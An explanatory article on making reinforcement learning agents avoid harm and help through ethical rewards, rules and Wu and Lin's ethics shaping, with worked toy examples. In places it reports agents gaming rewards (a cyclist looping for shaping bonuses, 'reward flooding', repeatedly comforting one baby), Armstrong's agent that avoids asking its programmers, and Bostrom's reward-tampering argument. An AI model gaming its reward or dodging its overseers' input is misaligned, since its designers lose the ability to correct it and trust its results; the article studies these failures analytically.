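# Teaching reinforcement learning agents to avoid harm and help people through rewards and rules

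## How a reinforcement learning agent comes to cause harm nobody asked for

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a number called a reward after each action, and gradually changes its behaviour to increase its total reward. The formula that produces the reward is called the reward function, and in most applications a designer writes it by hand.

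Designers usually write a reward function for a specific job. A delivery car's reward function rewards deliveries, and it has no term for harming cats unless a designer thought to add one. Since about 2015, a small line of research has looked for simple ways to fill such gaps: an extra reward or penalty, a written rule, or a limit on risk. Most of the experiments use toy worlds with a few dozen squares and a handful of moves. This limits what they can prove about real cars and robots, but it lets a reader follow the arithmetic and see why an agent did what it did.

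### The learning loop

At each step the agent receives a description of its situation, called the state, and chooses an action. The environment then moves to a new state, and the agent receives a task reward, a number that measures its progress on the job. *Reinforcement Learning As a Framework for Ethical Decision Making* (Abel, MacGlashan and Littman, 2016) describes this in the standard way, as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, the probabilities of moving from one state to another under each action, and a discount factor. "Markov" means that the probabilities for the next state depend only on the present state and action.

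The discount factor, written γ, lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. If the agent receives rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on, it tries to maximise

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives three steps from now counts as 7.29. An agent with a discount factor below 1 therefore has an incentive to reach rewards quickly, even if nobody told it to.

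The agent chooses actions according to its policy, which gives a probability for each action in each state. To improve the policy, many algorithms keep a table of Q-values. The Q-value of an action in a state, Q(s, a), is the agent's estimate of the total discounted reward it will receive if it takes that action now and follows its policy afterwards. If the Q-values are accurate, the agent can act well simply by taking the action with the highest Q-value in its current state.

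The estimates start out as guesses, and experience corrects them. One common method of correction is SARSA, whose name spells out the data it uses: state, action, reward, next state, next action. After each move the agent computes

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here s′ and a′ are the next state and the next action, and α is the learning rate, which sets how far one experience shifts the estimate. Suppose the agent currently values "drive forward" at 4. It drives forward, receives a reward of 0, and then takes an action with a Q-value of 6. With γ = 0.9, this move gives a new estimate of 0 + 0.9 × 6 = 5.4, which is 1.4 more than the old one. With α = 0.1, the agent closes a tenth of the gap, and the estimate rises to 4.14. The agent also makes some random moves, so that it tries actions it would otherwise neglect. Over thousands of steps, its estimates for earlier decisions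 come to reflect the reward they eventually lead to.

### A cat on the short route

Suppose the delivery car has to reach a depot four moves away. A cat is asleep on the square the car would enter on its second move, and going around it makes the trip six moves long. The car gets a reward of 10 for arriving and 0 for everything else, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. At the start, the direct route is worth 10 × 0.9³ = 7.29 and the detour is worth 10 × 0.9⁵, or about 5.90.

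The car drives over the cat because the cat doesn't affect either number. Nothing has malfunctioned, and the agent isn't trying to hurt the cat. More training makes this worse, because an agent that once wandered and sometimes missed the cat by luck learns to take the direct route every time.

The obvious repair is to charge for the cat. Designers call the general technique reward shaping: they add a further reward to the task reward in order to steer what the agent learns. In its simplest, additive form the agent receives

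total reward = task reward + ethical reward

where the ethical reward is negative for harm, positive for help and zero otherwise. Engineers often use shaping just to speed up learning, and then they want the best policy to stay the same. Here the best policy has to change. If hitting the cat costs 2, the SARSA step above comes out differently: the evidence is −2 + 5.4 = 3.4, and the estimate for driving forward falls from 4 to 3.94. Once learning has settled, the direct route is worth 7.29 − 0.9 × 2 = 5.49, less than the detour, and the car goes round.

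With a penalty of 1, the direct route would still be worth 6.39, more than the detour, so the car would still kill the cat. The break-even penalty on this road is about 1.54. It depends on the length of the detour, the discount factor and the reward for the delivery, none of which reflects the moral importance of the cat. If the reward doubles to 20, the break-even penalty doubles too, and a penalty of 2, which was enough before, no longer keeps the car from driving over the cat.

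The state matters as much as the reward. If the cat lies on the short route on a random half of trips, and the state tells the agent only its own position, then a penalty of 2 lowers the average value of the direct route by only 0.9, to 6.39, and the car takes it every time. The ethical reward still exists, but the agent can't tell when it applies. If the cat instead always sleeps on the same square, the car looks considerate but has only learned to avoid that square. *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (Knoks and Slavkovik, 2026) borrows a distinction from philosophy that fits this case. Someone who donates to a medical charity because people are dying responds to the feature of the situation that matters, while someone who donates because most doctors have brown eyes does the same thing for an irrelevant reason. In a toy world where the cat never moves, an observer can't tell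 whether the car is responding to the cat or to the square, but could find out by moving the cat.

### Sparing and helping

The duty so far has been not to harm a protected entity, meaning any person, animal or thing in the simulation that the agent is supposed to leave unhurt. An agent that does nothing meets this duty but fails a duty to help. Suppose the cat is gone and an elderly person is stranded one street over. The car can pick this person up on its third move, but the trip then takes six moves instead of four. Without an ethical reward, the car drives past for the same reason as before. A penalty for collisions doesn't change this, because the car hasn't hit anybody.

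Help therefore needs its own term in the reward. On this road, a pick-up bonus has to exceed about 1.71 before the detour earns more than the direct route. Unlike a penalty, the bonus can also give the agent a reason to repeat the helpful act. If the car can set its passenger down and collect the same passenger again for another bonus, circling the block may earn more than finishing the delivery. The bonus can also be harder to discover. A car that takes the shortest route will incur the collision penalty very soon, since the cat is in the way, but it may go a long time without finding the reward on a side street.

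Knoks and Slavkovik describe the engineering problem as designing agents that both avoid moral evil and foster moral good. They use a deliberately minimal definition of a moral agent, taken from the philosophers Floridi and Sanders, which covers anything whose actions can cause good or evil. A delivery car with a table of Q-values qualifies. The definition doesn't mention blame or understanding, and the experiments require neither.

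### Where a designer can intervene

Knoks and Slavkovik reconstruct the reasoning behind most of this work as the view that moral good and evil are just more goals for the user to specify, which standard learning methods can handle once someone has written them as a reward. They call this reasoning sensible but very general, and they complain that the criteria for calling the resulting behaviour moral are often unclear.

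Writing an ethical reward is the most direct intervention. *Instilling moral value alignment by means of multi-objective reinforcement learning* (Rodriguez-Soto, Serramia and colleagues, 2022) describes adding a reward from outside the environment as a common approach. The value of that reward can come from the designer's judgement or from a comparison with people. Wu and Lin's "ethics shaping" uses a comparison with people (*A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents*, 2017).

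A designer can also treat the task and ethics as separate objectives and choose the weight between them. In the road example above, the cat's penalty stays at 1 and is multiplied by the weight before being added to the delivery reward. The arithmetic is the same, but the weight makes explicit how much delivery a cat is worth, and the designer can ask what weight would guarantee the detour.

Another possibility is a constraint that limits expected harm, with the agent maximising its task reward within that limit. Doubling the reward for deliveries does not raise the limit.

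Finally, a rule can be separate from the reward and block or correct the agent's actions. Briggs and Scheutz gave a robot this kind of check in 2015. As Abel and colleagues describe it, before obeying an instruction the robot checks conditions such as whether it knows how to do the task and whether doing it would violate a normative principle, and it refuses if it can prove that the goal is unsafe. They consider it a weakness that the robot cannot reason about any condition that nobody encoded in advance. Rules like these share the reward function's original problem, because a designer who forgot the cat when writing the reward can also forget it when writing the rules.

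*Learning Machine Morality* (2023) groups the field in a similar way, into rewards based on moral frameworks, systems that follow principles, and learning under safety constraints. It favours hybrids that combine explicit principles with learning from experience. Ghasemi and Crowley (2025) criticise the whole range of approaches in *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning*. They argue that constraints and rules struggle when a situation is ambiguous or keeps changing, and that a single reward number combines different moral considerations, hides the trade-offs between them and encourages agents to game the measure. The delivery car is an example of a hidden trade-off, because its total reward fell by the same amount whether it hit a cat or arrived late enough. Ghasemi and Crowley propose treating ethics as a set of stable dispositions in the policy.

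### Cake or Death, and ethics as a hidden fact

All these interventions assume that the designer knows the right ethical reward. Some early theoretical work assumed instead that the agent is uncertain about right and wrong and has to learn the difference. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, used a thought experiment from an Eddie Izzard comedy sketch to show how easily this learning goes wrong.

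In a toy model, an agent can either bake one cake or cause three deaths. It gives equal probability to two hypotheses, that only cakes matter and are worth 1 each, or that only deaths matter and are worth 1 each. It can ask its programmers which is right, and it will accept their answer. If it doesn't ask, it causes three deaths, because their expected value is 1.5 and the cake's is 0.5. If it asks, it is equally likely to end up baking the cake or causing the deaths. It would be sensible to score each outcome by the values the programmers' answer would give the agent, which makes asking worth (1 + 3)/2 = 2 on average. But an agent that scores its future actions by its present, undecided values still counts the cake as 0.5 and the deaths as 1.5. Asking then averages only 1, less than the 1.5 it expects without asking, so it doesn't ask. Armstrong remarks that this mistake is obvious in the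 toy model but easy to make without noticing.

Correct scoring removes that version of the problem but leaves a worse one. Suppose the agent predicts that the answer will be "cake", but its values stay at fifty-fifty until somebody tells it. Asking now leads to one cake and a score of 1. Not asking leads to three deaths, each worth half a point, and a score of 1.5, so the agent has an incentive not to ask. Armstrong proposes a condition called conservation of expected ethics, which requires that no action change, on average, the probability the agent gives to any hypothesis about what is right, so an agent that can predict the answer must already have adopted it.

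Even this condition is too weak. Suppose the agent doesn't know whether cake or death is the easy option, of which it can make three, and expects to be told that the moral option is the hard one, of which it can make only one. Being told this would lower its expected score from 1.5 to 1, so it would prefer not to be told, even though cake and death remain equally likely to be the moral option throughout. The condition must therefore also hold given any further fact.

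Abel and colleagues avoid this difficulty by treating the true ethical utility function as a hidden part of the state. The agent cannot observe this function directly, but it can learn about it from answers and other observations. This makes the problem a partially observable Markov decision process, in which the policy depends on the whole history of observations and the agent weighs each possible hidden state by its probability. In Cake or Death, the reward is 1 for baking if the hidden state is "cake", 3 for killing if it is "death", and 0 otherwise. If asking is free, the expected reward is 2 with asking and 1.5 without, so the agent asks. It gains nothing by avoiding the answer, because its beliefs do not affect the hidden state.

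"Reinforcement Learning as a Framework for Ethical Decision Making" tests its formalism on two toy problems, Cake or Death and a new dilemma called Burning Room, which extends a problem from Briggs and Scheutz's work on robots that should reject some instructions. The experiments show that the formalism is coherent, but they give little evidence about whether it could be used at scale. Scaling it up would be hard because no algorithm can find the optimal policy in general when the horizon is infinite, and with a finite horizon the computation is possible but intractable. Someone must also supply the list of ethical utility functions that might be true and a model of how human behaviour bears on them.

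Abel and colleagues also respond to an objection to the whole approach, Nick Bostrom's argument in *Superintelligence* (2014) that a clever enough agent would tamper with its reward signal instead of doing its job. They reply that this applies to an agent that maximises the reward events it observes. An agent that knows its reward function and uses it to evaluate plans gains nothing from altering the signal. The delivery car shows that an agent can do harm without tampering, even when its reward signal works exactly as written.

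Later experimenters, whose number grew steadily after 2020, have mostly taken the easier approach of fixing the ethical reward in advance. Few of them try to implement a particular moral theory, and many don't say whose idea of right and wrong the reward expresses. There is no accepted benchmark. Research groups tend to build their own small worlds and compare their agent with one that has no ethical component. This is an easy test to pass. The car with a penalty of 2 passes it on a road with one cat, but so would a car that had only learned to avoid a square.

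## A robot in a room of babies: learning restraint and help from human behaviour

A designer can set a penalty for hitting a cat only after thinking of that possibility. To spare designers that work, Yueh-Hua Wu and Shou-De Lin of National Taiwan University proposed computing the ethical reward from records of ordinary human behaviour. *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents* appeared in 2017 and went to the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence in 2018. In their example, the designer would reward a shopping robot only for finding items and checking out, and the robot would learn from human data to help elderly customers, assist lost children and report wet floors.

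### Why not write the rewards, or infer them

Wu and Lin object to writing ethical rewards by hand because listing every situation that might matter takes a lot of work and may be impossible. They also argue that the right judgement can change with the circumstances, so a reward that was sound at first may later be wrong.

Inverse reinforcement learning was the established alternative. It infers a reward function that would explain a given policy, usually in the form of recorded behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and finds a policy. In *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics*, Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik (2024) give the example of a robot that watches a person demonstrate a task and learns the reward function while imitating them. The inferred reward can also apply to states that no demonstrator visited, which saves work.

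But the demonstrators have to perform the robot's own task. Wu and Lin point out that such demonstrations are costly, tend to come from a few people with their own biases, and may show a poor way of doing the job. They also cite an argument by Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz that inverse reinforcement learning cannot learn norms that depend on past events unless the state records the relevant history.

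Wu and Lin prefer to use records of people doing any activity, such as jogging or wandering around a shopping district. This relies on their assumption that most human behaviour is ethical, whatever its goal. If the people in the data have many different goals, no single destination dominates, but almost all of them avoid walking over babies. Wu and Lin limit the claim to ethical decisions that don't depend on the goal, such as helping an injured person.

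Even if people are generally decent, the method can give wrong results because it treats what they rarely do as wrong and what they nearly always do as right. People out for a stroll rarely take a tin from the top shelf of a supermarket, so the method could discourage a shopping robot from doing so, even though its job may require it all day. Many people also walk past beggars, and the method could teach a robot that this is right.

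### From counted actions to a human policy

The human data consist of pairs, each recording a state and the action somebody took in it. To turn these into a policy, Wu and Lin borrow a formula from Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, in *Policy Shaping*. In the original setting, a person watches an agent and labels its moves "right" or "wrong". For each action a in a state, Δ(a) is the number of "right" labels minus the number of "wrong" ones. C is the probability that a label agrees with the best policy. If exactly one action is best in each state, the probability that it is a satisfies

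P(a) ∝ C^Δ(a) × (1 − C)^(sum of Δ over the other actions)

where ∝ means "proportional to": the designer computes the right-hand side for every action and divides by the total.

Wu and Lin have no labels, so they count each recorded human action as one "right". To imitate a mixture of positive and negative feedback, they then shift the counts in each state so that they average zero. The shift doesn't change the resulting policy, which depends only on the differences between counts. Each extra observation of an action multiplies its probability, relative to the others, by C/(1 − C), which is 19 because Wu and Lin set C at 0.95.

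Suppose a robot stands in front of a baby and can go left, go right or go across the baby. The data contain one person who went left, one who went right and nobody who went across. Going across gets a weight of 1, and the other two moves get 19 each. Dividing by their sum, 39, gives a human policy with probabilities of about 0.026 for across and 0.487 for each of the others, so two observations are enough to make crossing the baby look very unusual.

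The formula becomes nearly certain just as quickly about harmless choices. If six people went left and four went right, the weights differ by a factor of 19², or 361, and going right gets a probability of only 0.3%. This makes sense in the original setting, where Griffith and colleagues assume that the person has one best action in mind, so a lean towards one action is evidence of which it is. In keeping with this assumption, they subtracted 10 from the reward of any additional optimal action in their test games. Among people out walking, though, a split of six to four means only that both ways are fine.

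### A reward from the gap between two policies

Comparing the two policies also requires converting the robot's Q-values into probabilities. Wu and Lin use the Boltzmann distribution, in which the probability of an action is proportional to e^(Q/T). The temperature T sets how strongly the policy favours actions with high Q-values. The robot uses these probabilities only for the comparison, not to choose its moves.

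The gap between the policies is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution lies from another and is zero when they are equal:

D = sum over all actions of P_agent(a) × ln [P_agent(a) / P_human(a)]

For each action the robot takes, the ethical reward is then

- −cₙ × D, if the agent's probability for the action is higher than the human one and the human one is below a threshold τₙ;
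- +cₚ × D, if the agent's probability for the action is lower than the human one and the human one is above a threshold τₚ;
- 0 in every other case.

The penalty is meant for things people almost never do, such as hurting somebody, so τₙ should be close to zero. The bonus is meant for things people nearly always do, such as stopping for a badly injured person, so τₚ should be high. The scale factors cₙ and cₚ let the designer weight restraint and help separately.

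Take a robot that is inclined to walk over the baby. Its policy is 0.7 for across, 0.2 for left and 0.1 for right, and the human policy is 0.02, 0.49 and 0.49. The divergence is

D = 0.7 ln(0.7/0.02) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.49) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.49) ≈ 2.49 − 0.18 − 0.16 = 2.15

With τₙ = 0.05 and τₚ = 0.4, the rewards are as follows.

| Move | Agent's probability | Human probability | Ethical reward |
|---|---|---|---|
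| Across the baby | 0.70 | 0.02 | −2.15 cₙ |
| Left | 0.20 | 0.49 | +2.15 cₚ |
| Right | 0.10 | 0.49 | +2.15 cₚ |

If τₚ were 0.5, neither left nor right would earn anything, because two equally popular moves can't both have a probability above one half.

The same number, 2.15, appears in every row because D describes the whole distribution. The bonuses for going left and right are therefore equal, even though the robot neglects going right more. If the robot's policy changes to 0.1 for across, 0.2 for left and 0.7 for right, D falls to 0.23. The bonus for going left then falls to about a ninth of its previous value, although the robot and the people are each as likely to go left as before.

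The penalty also depends on the amount of data. If one person goes left, one goes right and nobody goes across, D is about 2.0 for a robot that favours crossing. If ten go left and ten go right, D is about 20.5. The penalty for walking over a baby in a busy part of the room is therefore roughly ten times the penalty in a quiet corner, unless the designer caps the counts.

The method is simple to add to an existing system. It changes only the reward, so it works with most reinforcement learning algorithms, as Wu and Lin say. But unlike the fixed penalty for hitting a cat, this ethical reward changes as the robot learns, because its formula includes the robot's Q-values.

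### Grab a Milk

Wu and Lin tested the method in a room of 10 by 10 squares. The robot starts in one corner, and the milk is in the opposite one. There are 16 babies, five of them crying. When the robot enters a baby's square, it comforts the baby if the baby is crying and hurts it if the baby is quiet. The task reward is 20 for reaching the milk and −1 for every other move. This reward does not depend on the babies, and the state consists only of the robot's coordinates.

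The shortest routes take 18 moves, nine in each of two directions, which can be ordered in 48,620 ways. Before discounting, each route earns 20 − 17 = 3, however many babies the robot walks over. If the babies were scattered at random over the 98 squares other than the two corners, a shortest route would cross on average about 1.9 quiet babies and 0.9 crying ones.

The human data came from simulated people who walked at random but followed two rules, each with probability 0.95. They didn't step on quiet babies, and when they stood next to a crying baby, they went to comfort it.

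The experiment compared SARSA, the learning method from the road example, with and without ethics shaping. Averaged over 1,000 runs, the robots with ethics shaping learned to cross fewer quiet babies and comfort more crying ones. Averaged over 150 runs, the additional goals did not significantly affect how quickly the robots learned the task itself.

The robots also comforted more babies than the simulated people did. A simulated person reacts only to a baby on the next square and otherwise wanders. A robot with Q-values also learns the value of moves that lead to a bonus, so after enough episodes it heads for a crying baby from several squares away. Wu and Lin present this as an advantage over direct imitation, which would also copy the people's shortcomings. The advantage is real, but it is easy to outperform simulated people who wander aimlessly.

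The result depends on turning the human policy into a reward, a step that Griffith and colleagues had deliberately avoided. Their method, Advise, multiplies the human policy by the agent's own and chooses actions from the product. In a small version of Pac-Man, with perfect feedback after every move, Advise scored 0.77 and reward shaping scored 0.54, where zero is the unaided learner's score. When feedback came half of the time and only 80% of it was consistent, reward shaping did slightly better, scoring 0.17 against 0.13. Advise never adds the feedback to the Q-values as a reward, so in the room of babies, a robot using it would behave well next to a crying baby but would have no reason to cross the room to reach one.

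The room has so many equally short routes that the robot can often avoid a quiet baby without taking an extra step. It is therefore less impressive that the robot learns about as fast as an agent without ethics. Wu and Lin's two driving tasks are harder, because helping or avoiding someone can mean a collision.

Wu and Lin also claim that ethics shaping makes exploration less dangerous, because the penalties arrive during training and reduce the total number of unethical moves. The total does fall, but the robot gets a penalty only after it has stepped on a baby. Its table has a separate entry for each square and direction, so there can be up to 44 entries for stepping on 11 quiet babies.

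### Two rules in the data, two numbers to tune

Ethics shaping was meant to spare the designer from having to foresee ethical problems, but in Grab a Milk, Wu and Lin foresaw both of the problems in the task. They wrote one rule about quiet babies and one about crying babies, used the rules to generate walks, and then recovered the rules from the walks by counting. Writing a penalty and a bonus directly would have been less work. They say they synthesised the data to see how much ethics shaping could influence a learner, and the experiment does show that influence. It doesn't measure whether the method saves any rule-writing, and it can't test the assumption that most people behave ethically, because the simulated people were programmed to behave ethically.

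Real data would also be hard to use, because the formula compares the robot with people in the same state. In Grab a Milk, the simulated people walk around the robot's own room, but recordings from a shopping district would contain no squares from inside the supermarket. If nobody has stood on a square, all four moves there get a human probability of 0.25, which is neither near zero nor high, so the ethical reward is zero. Somebody would have to describe both places in shared terms, such as "a person is lying on the floor ahead". Choosing those terms requires much of the foresight that the method was supposed to make unnecessary. Later researchers have looked for other sources of judgement. *Addressing Moral Uncertainty using Large Language Models for Ethical Decision-Making* (Dubey, Dailisan and Mahajan, 2025), for example, replaces human feedback with feedback from a language model.

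Choosing the scale factors also takes foresight. Wu and Lin report the best performance they found across different learning rates, discount factors and values of cₙ and cₚ. But to know which cₙ is best, a designer has to count the babies the robot hurts, and so must already know that hurting babies is bad.

It is easy to pick a cₙ that is too small, because the penalty shrinks as the robot becomes less inclined to cross. Suppose that going around the baby takes two extra moves and so lowers the total reward by 2, leaving aside discounting and the bonus. The robot in the table above, which strongly favoured crossing, has a D of 2.15, so with cₙ = 1 the penalty is initially greater than 2. But when the robot is indifferent, all three Q-values are equal, its policy is one third for each move, and D is only 0.68. For the robot to end up preferring the detour, cₙ therefore has to exceed about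 2.9. With cₙ = 1, the robot favours crossing slightly less than it did at first, but crossing still has the highest Q-value.

### Why the added reward cannot be a safe one

Reward shaping speeds up learning by adding extra rewards. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out the conditions under which these rewards cannot change which policy is best. Klassen (2016), in a presentation of their work with the same title, begins with an example of what goes wrong otherwise. A cyclist loses 1 for every move and gets 100 for reaching a goal at the right-hand end of a row of squares. To hurry the cyclist along, a designer adds a reward of 3 for each move to the right. Going one square right and one square back now gives 2 − 1 = 1, so the cyclist can keep gaining reward by going back and forth for ever. Randløv and Alstrøm ran into the same problem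 in 1998, when they rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away. It rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

The remedy is to give each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and to pay only for differences in potential:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

If the potential rises by 3 with each square, and there is no discounting, the cyclist gains 3 by going right and loses 3 by coming back. Over a whole route, the potential of every intermediate state is added once and subtracted once in the discounted total, so it cancels. If the goal has a potential of zero, only −Φ(start) is left, which is the same for every route. In any given state, all Q-values shift by the same amount, so the best action stays the best. Müller and Kudenko (2025) note that the ranking of all the other policies by their returns also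 stays the same. *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization* cites a result by Wiewiora that makes this intuitive: in Q-learning, a close relative of SARSA, potential-based shaping has exactly the same effect as starting with different Q-values.

*Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization* (2023) adds that a potential cannot depend on the action, which further limits what such a reward can express.

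This safety is useless for protecting a baby. Suppose a quiet baby's square has a potential of −5 and every other square has a potential of 0, with γ = 0.9. The robot loses 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 when it steps on the baby and gains 5 when it steps off. Because the gain comes one move later, it is discounted to 4.5. The two cancel, and the route over the baby is worth exactly what it was before. A reward of this form couldn't even break the tie between the 48,620 shortest routes in favour of the gentle ones.

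An ethical reward that is supposed to change the best policy therefore has to take some other form. Ng and colleagues proved that, unless the designer knows more about the environment, any other form of added reward may change the best policy to one that does worse on the original task. The designer wants some of these changes, but the theorem does not rule out unwanted ones, such as a robot that never fetches the milk, so the designer has to look for them by experiment.

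The theorem also supports Wu and Lin's decision not to use inverse reinforcement learning. If adding a potential-based term leaves the best behaviour unchanged, even a perfect record of that behaviour fits many reward functions, and nobody can tell from the record alone which is correct. Ethics shaping avoids this ambiguity because it compares two policies directly, without inferring what the people were trying to achieve.

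### Comforting the same baby twice

The robot may have an incentive to keep returning to the same crying baby, like the delivery car that could collect the same passenger again. Its state contains only its coordinates, so it cannot distinguish a baby it has just comforted from one that is still crying. The formula uses no other information about the baby, so it can reward the same move again. Each round trip reduces the task reward by 2. Without discounting, if the bonus stayed above 2, the robot would earn more reward by going back and forth than by fetching the milk.

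Wu and Lin don't say whether the robot can comfort a baby more than once, or whether their count of babies helped includes repeats. Their formula does limit the bonus, which stops once the robot's probability of making the move exceeds the human probability. The robots also learned the main task about as well as those without ethics shaping, so endless circling can't have been common at the settings Wu and Lin reported, though a larger cₚ could still produce it.

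Comforting a baby once and then moving on is a norm that depends on the past. Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz thought inverse reinforcement learning would miss such norms. Wu and Lin claim that ethics shaping can handle them if the designer keeps a queue of recent observations for each state, so that the human policy follows changes in behaviour. A queue would help if people's customs changed from one year to the next, but the robot couldn't use it to check whether it had already comforted a particular baby.

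For that, the state must record what has already happened. As Klassen describes it, Ng and colleagues did this in a grid world where the agent had to collect numbered flags in order, by enlarging the state to keep track of the flags already picked up. With five crying babies, each either comforted or not, the room would have 3,200 states instead of 100, and the human data would have to cover all of them.

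Repeated bonuses remain a practical problem. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) had language models write shaping rewards for agents that had to find keys and open doors. One of the two most common failures was "reward flooding", in which an agent can accumulate shaping reward without finishing its task. Their reward functions can store information during an episode, so that a milestone is rewarded only once. They also run a simple automatic check that raises a warning if the average shaped reward is above 0.5 while the agent completes its task less than 20% of the time. This check could catch a robot that spends its day going back and forth beside a crying baby, but it would miss one that walks over three quiet babies to reach the milk on time, because that robot completes its task.

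## A car that must spare wounded cats and pick up stranded elderly people

In the room of babies, the robot could often be gentle without taking a longer route, because thousands of routes to the milk were equally short. The other two tasks in *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents* take place on a road, where steering round an animal or towards a person can cause a crash. In "Driving and Avoiding", the car should avoid hitting wounded cats lying in the lanes. In "Driving and Rescuing", it should pick up elderly people with dementia who are stuck in the traffic. The car again learns using SARSA and the same shaping formula.

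### Three moves on a five-lane road

Wu and Lin adapted the road from a driving simulation that Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng published in 2004. The agent's car drives faster than all the other cars, which can appear in any lane. At each step it can go straight or move one lane to the left or right, but it has no brake.

The state consists of 17 features. Five record which lane the car is in. The other twelve give the distance, in coarse steps, to the nearest car and the nearest cat in the car's own lane and in the lanes on either side, with two features for each of the six distances. Wu and Lin don't explain the coding, but if every feature is yes or no, each distance can take at most four values, so there are at most 5 × 4⁶ = 20,480 states, compared with 100 in the room of babies.

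The car's state includes the distance to the cat, whereas the robot's state held only the robot's coordinates. The car can therefore learn to steer around a cat wherever it lies, and a record of someone dodging a cat on one stretch of road is useful on every other stretch. But someone had to think of including that distance, because without it no amount of human data could have taught the car to spare cats.

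The car sees only three of the five lanes and has little time to react to a cat. If, for example, it covers three car lengths per step and the other cars cover two, it gains one length per step on a car and three on a cat, which doesn't move. It therefore has a third as much time to avoid a cat as it has to avoid a car at the same distance. Wu and Lin acknowledge that the agent's limited horizon makes some collisions unavoidable.

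The task reward is −20 for a collision and +0.5 for each move straight ahead, with nothing for cats, speed or reaching a destination. One collision therefore cancels the reward from forty straight moves, while swerving out of a lane and back to avoid a cat on an empty road lowers the total reward by only 1.

### Fewer cats hit, about as many collisions

The human data again come from simulated drivers. They change lanes to avoid hitting cats and, as a second priority, to avoid collisions. Wu and Lin added some randomness to the driving for variety.

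Wu and Lin present their results as learning curves averaged over 150 runs and compare them only in words, without a table of values. They write that the car with ethics shaping hit significantly fewer cats than the car without it, and that the two did not differ significantly in cumulative reward or number of collisions. The error bars show one standard error and the paper reports no statistical test, so "significantly" describes how far apart the curves are.

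Wu and Lin conclude from this that ethics shaping can resolve conflicts between performance and ethics, but the evidence is weak. If the car hit fewer cats without colliding more often, there was probably a free lane beside most of the cats it spared, so the two goals hardly conflicted.

Two opposite effects may also have cancelled out. The simulated drivers avoid collisions as well as cats, so when no cat is nearby, the formula can add a penalty for steering into another car to the penalty of 20 already in the task reward. Ethics shaping may therefore have prevented some collisions on stretches without cats and caused others where a cat was in the way. Testing this would require a separate count of collisions in situations where every way around the cat was risky.

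### One cat and two cars

Suppose the car is in the middle lane and a cat lies ahead of it. Another car is alongside in the left lane, so moving left would certainly cause a collision. A slower car is ahead in the right lane, close enough that moving right would cause a collision one time in four. To simplify the arithmetic, assume that later rewards are the same whichever move the car makes.

| Move | Result | Expected task reward |
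|---|---|---|
| Straight | Hits the cat | +0.5 |
| Right | Collides one time in four | −5 |
| Left | Collides | −20 |

Without an ethical reward, the car drives over the cat. A fixed penalty for hitting the cat changes this only if it is greater than 5.5. With a penalty of 3, driving straight is worth −2.5, which is still better than the −5 for moving right. With a penalty of 8, driving straight is worth −7.5, so the car moves right despite a one-in-four chance of a crash.

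More generally, if the safest way round the cat carries a collision risk of q, the car will spare the cat only if the penalty exceeds 20q + 0.5. The penalty therefore sets the largest collision risk the car will take to spare a cat. This limit is 37.5% with a penalty of 8, and with any penalty above 20.5 the car will spare the cat even if a collision is certain.

Ethics shaping makes this limit harder to foresee, because the penalty isn't fixed. Suppose the data contain two people in this situation, and both moved right. With Wu and Lin's confidence setting of 0.95, moving right gets a human probability of 99.4%, and each of the other moves gets 0.3%. As with the robot and the baby, the test case is an indifferent car, here one choosing between going straight and moving right, which gives a KL divergence of about 2.26. If both scale factors are 1, shaping subtracts 2.26 from the reward for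 going straight and adds 2.26 to the reward for moving right. This shifts the comparison by about 4.5 in favour of moving right, which is less than the 5.5 required, so the car still drives over the cat.

If the data contain ten people who all moved right, the divergence is about 14 and the shift is about 28. The car now moves right, and it would do so even if the risk of a collision there were 90%, because the shift exceeds the break-even value of 18.5 for that risk. With eight fewer records of the same behaviour, the car won't take a one-in-four risk of a collision to spare a cat.

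The human data can't correct this, because the simulated drivers would also take the 90% risk. Their rule is to spare the cat first and then compare the lanes, and the right-hand lane is still safer than the left. They move right at either level of risk, so the records don't show how much risk is too much.

Wu and Lin give no values for the scale factors or the two thresholds, so readers can't calculate how much risk the trained car accepts. Repeating the experiment with a range of scale factors would have shown at what point sparing more cats starts to cause more collisions.

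### Cats before collisions

The simulated drivers' priorities are the reverse of those in the task reward, which subtracts 20 for a collision and nothing for hitting a cat. When avoiding a cat conflicts with avoiding a collision, the shaping formula can give the car a bonus for steering into another vehicle, because the drivers in the data did that. Few people would endorse this priority if the other cars have passengers. It also has little to do with the safety of the car's own occupants. The Wall Street Journal's *How Will Self Driving Cars Learn to Make Life and Death Choices* (2024) points out that a collision with a moose or deer can endanger the people in a car, while cats and dogs are less of a risk.

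Wu and Lin partly answer this by using the cats to represent other road victims, such as people injured in accidents or elderly people with dementia. Risking a dented door is much easier to defend when the car swerves around an injured person. But the state doesn't distinguish a cat from a person, or an empty parked car from a full minibus, so the car learns one trade-off between sparing whatever is lying in the road and avoiding collisions, and applies it in every case.

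The ranking also goes beyond the goal-independent decisions that the method was supposed to handle. Wu and Lin count avoiding animals while driving among these, which is reasonable when a lane is free. But when the car can spare the cat only by risking a crash, the decision depends on the goal, because the car's main goal is to avoid collisions. Driving data might well show that most people try not to hit animals. How much danger to other people they would accept to avoid hitting one is a separate question, and in this experiment the designers answered it themselves when they wrote the drivers' rule.

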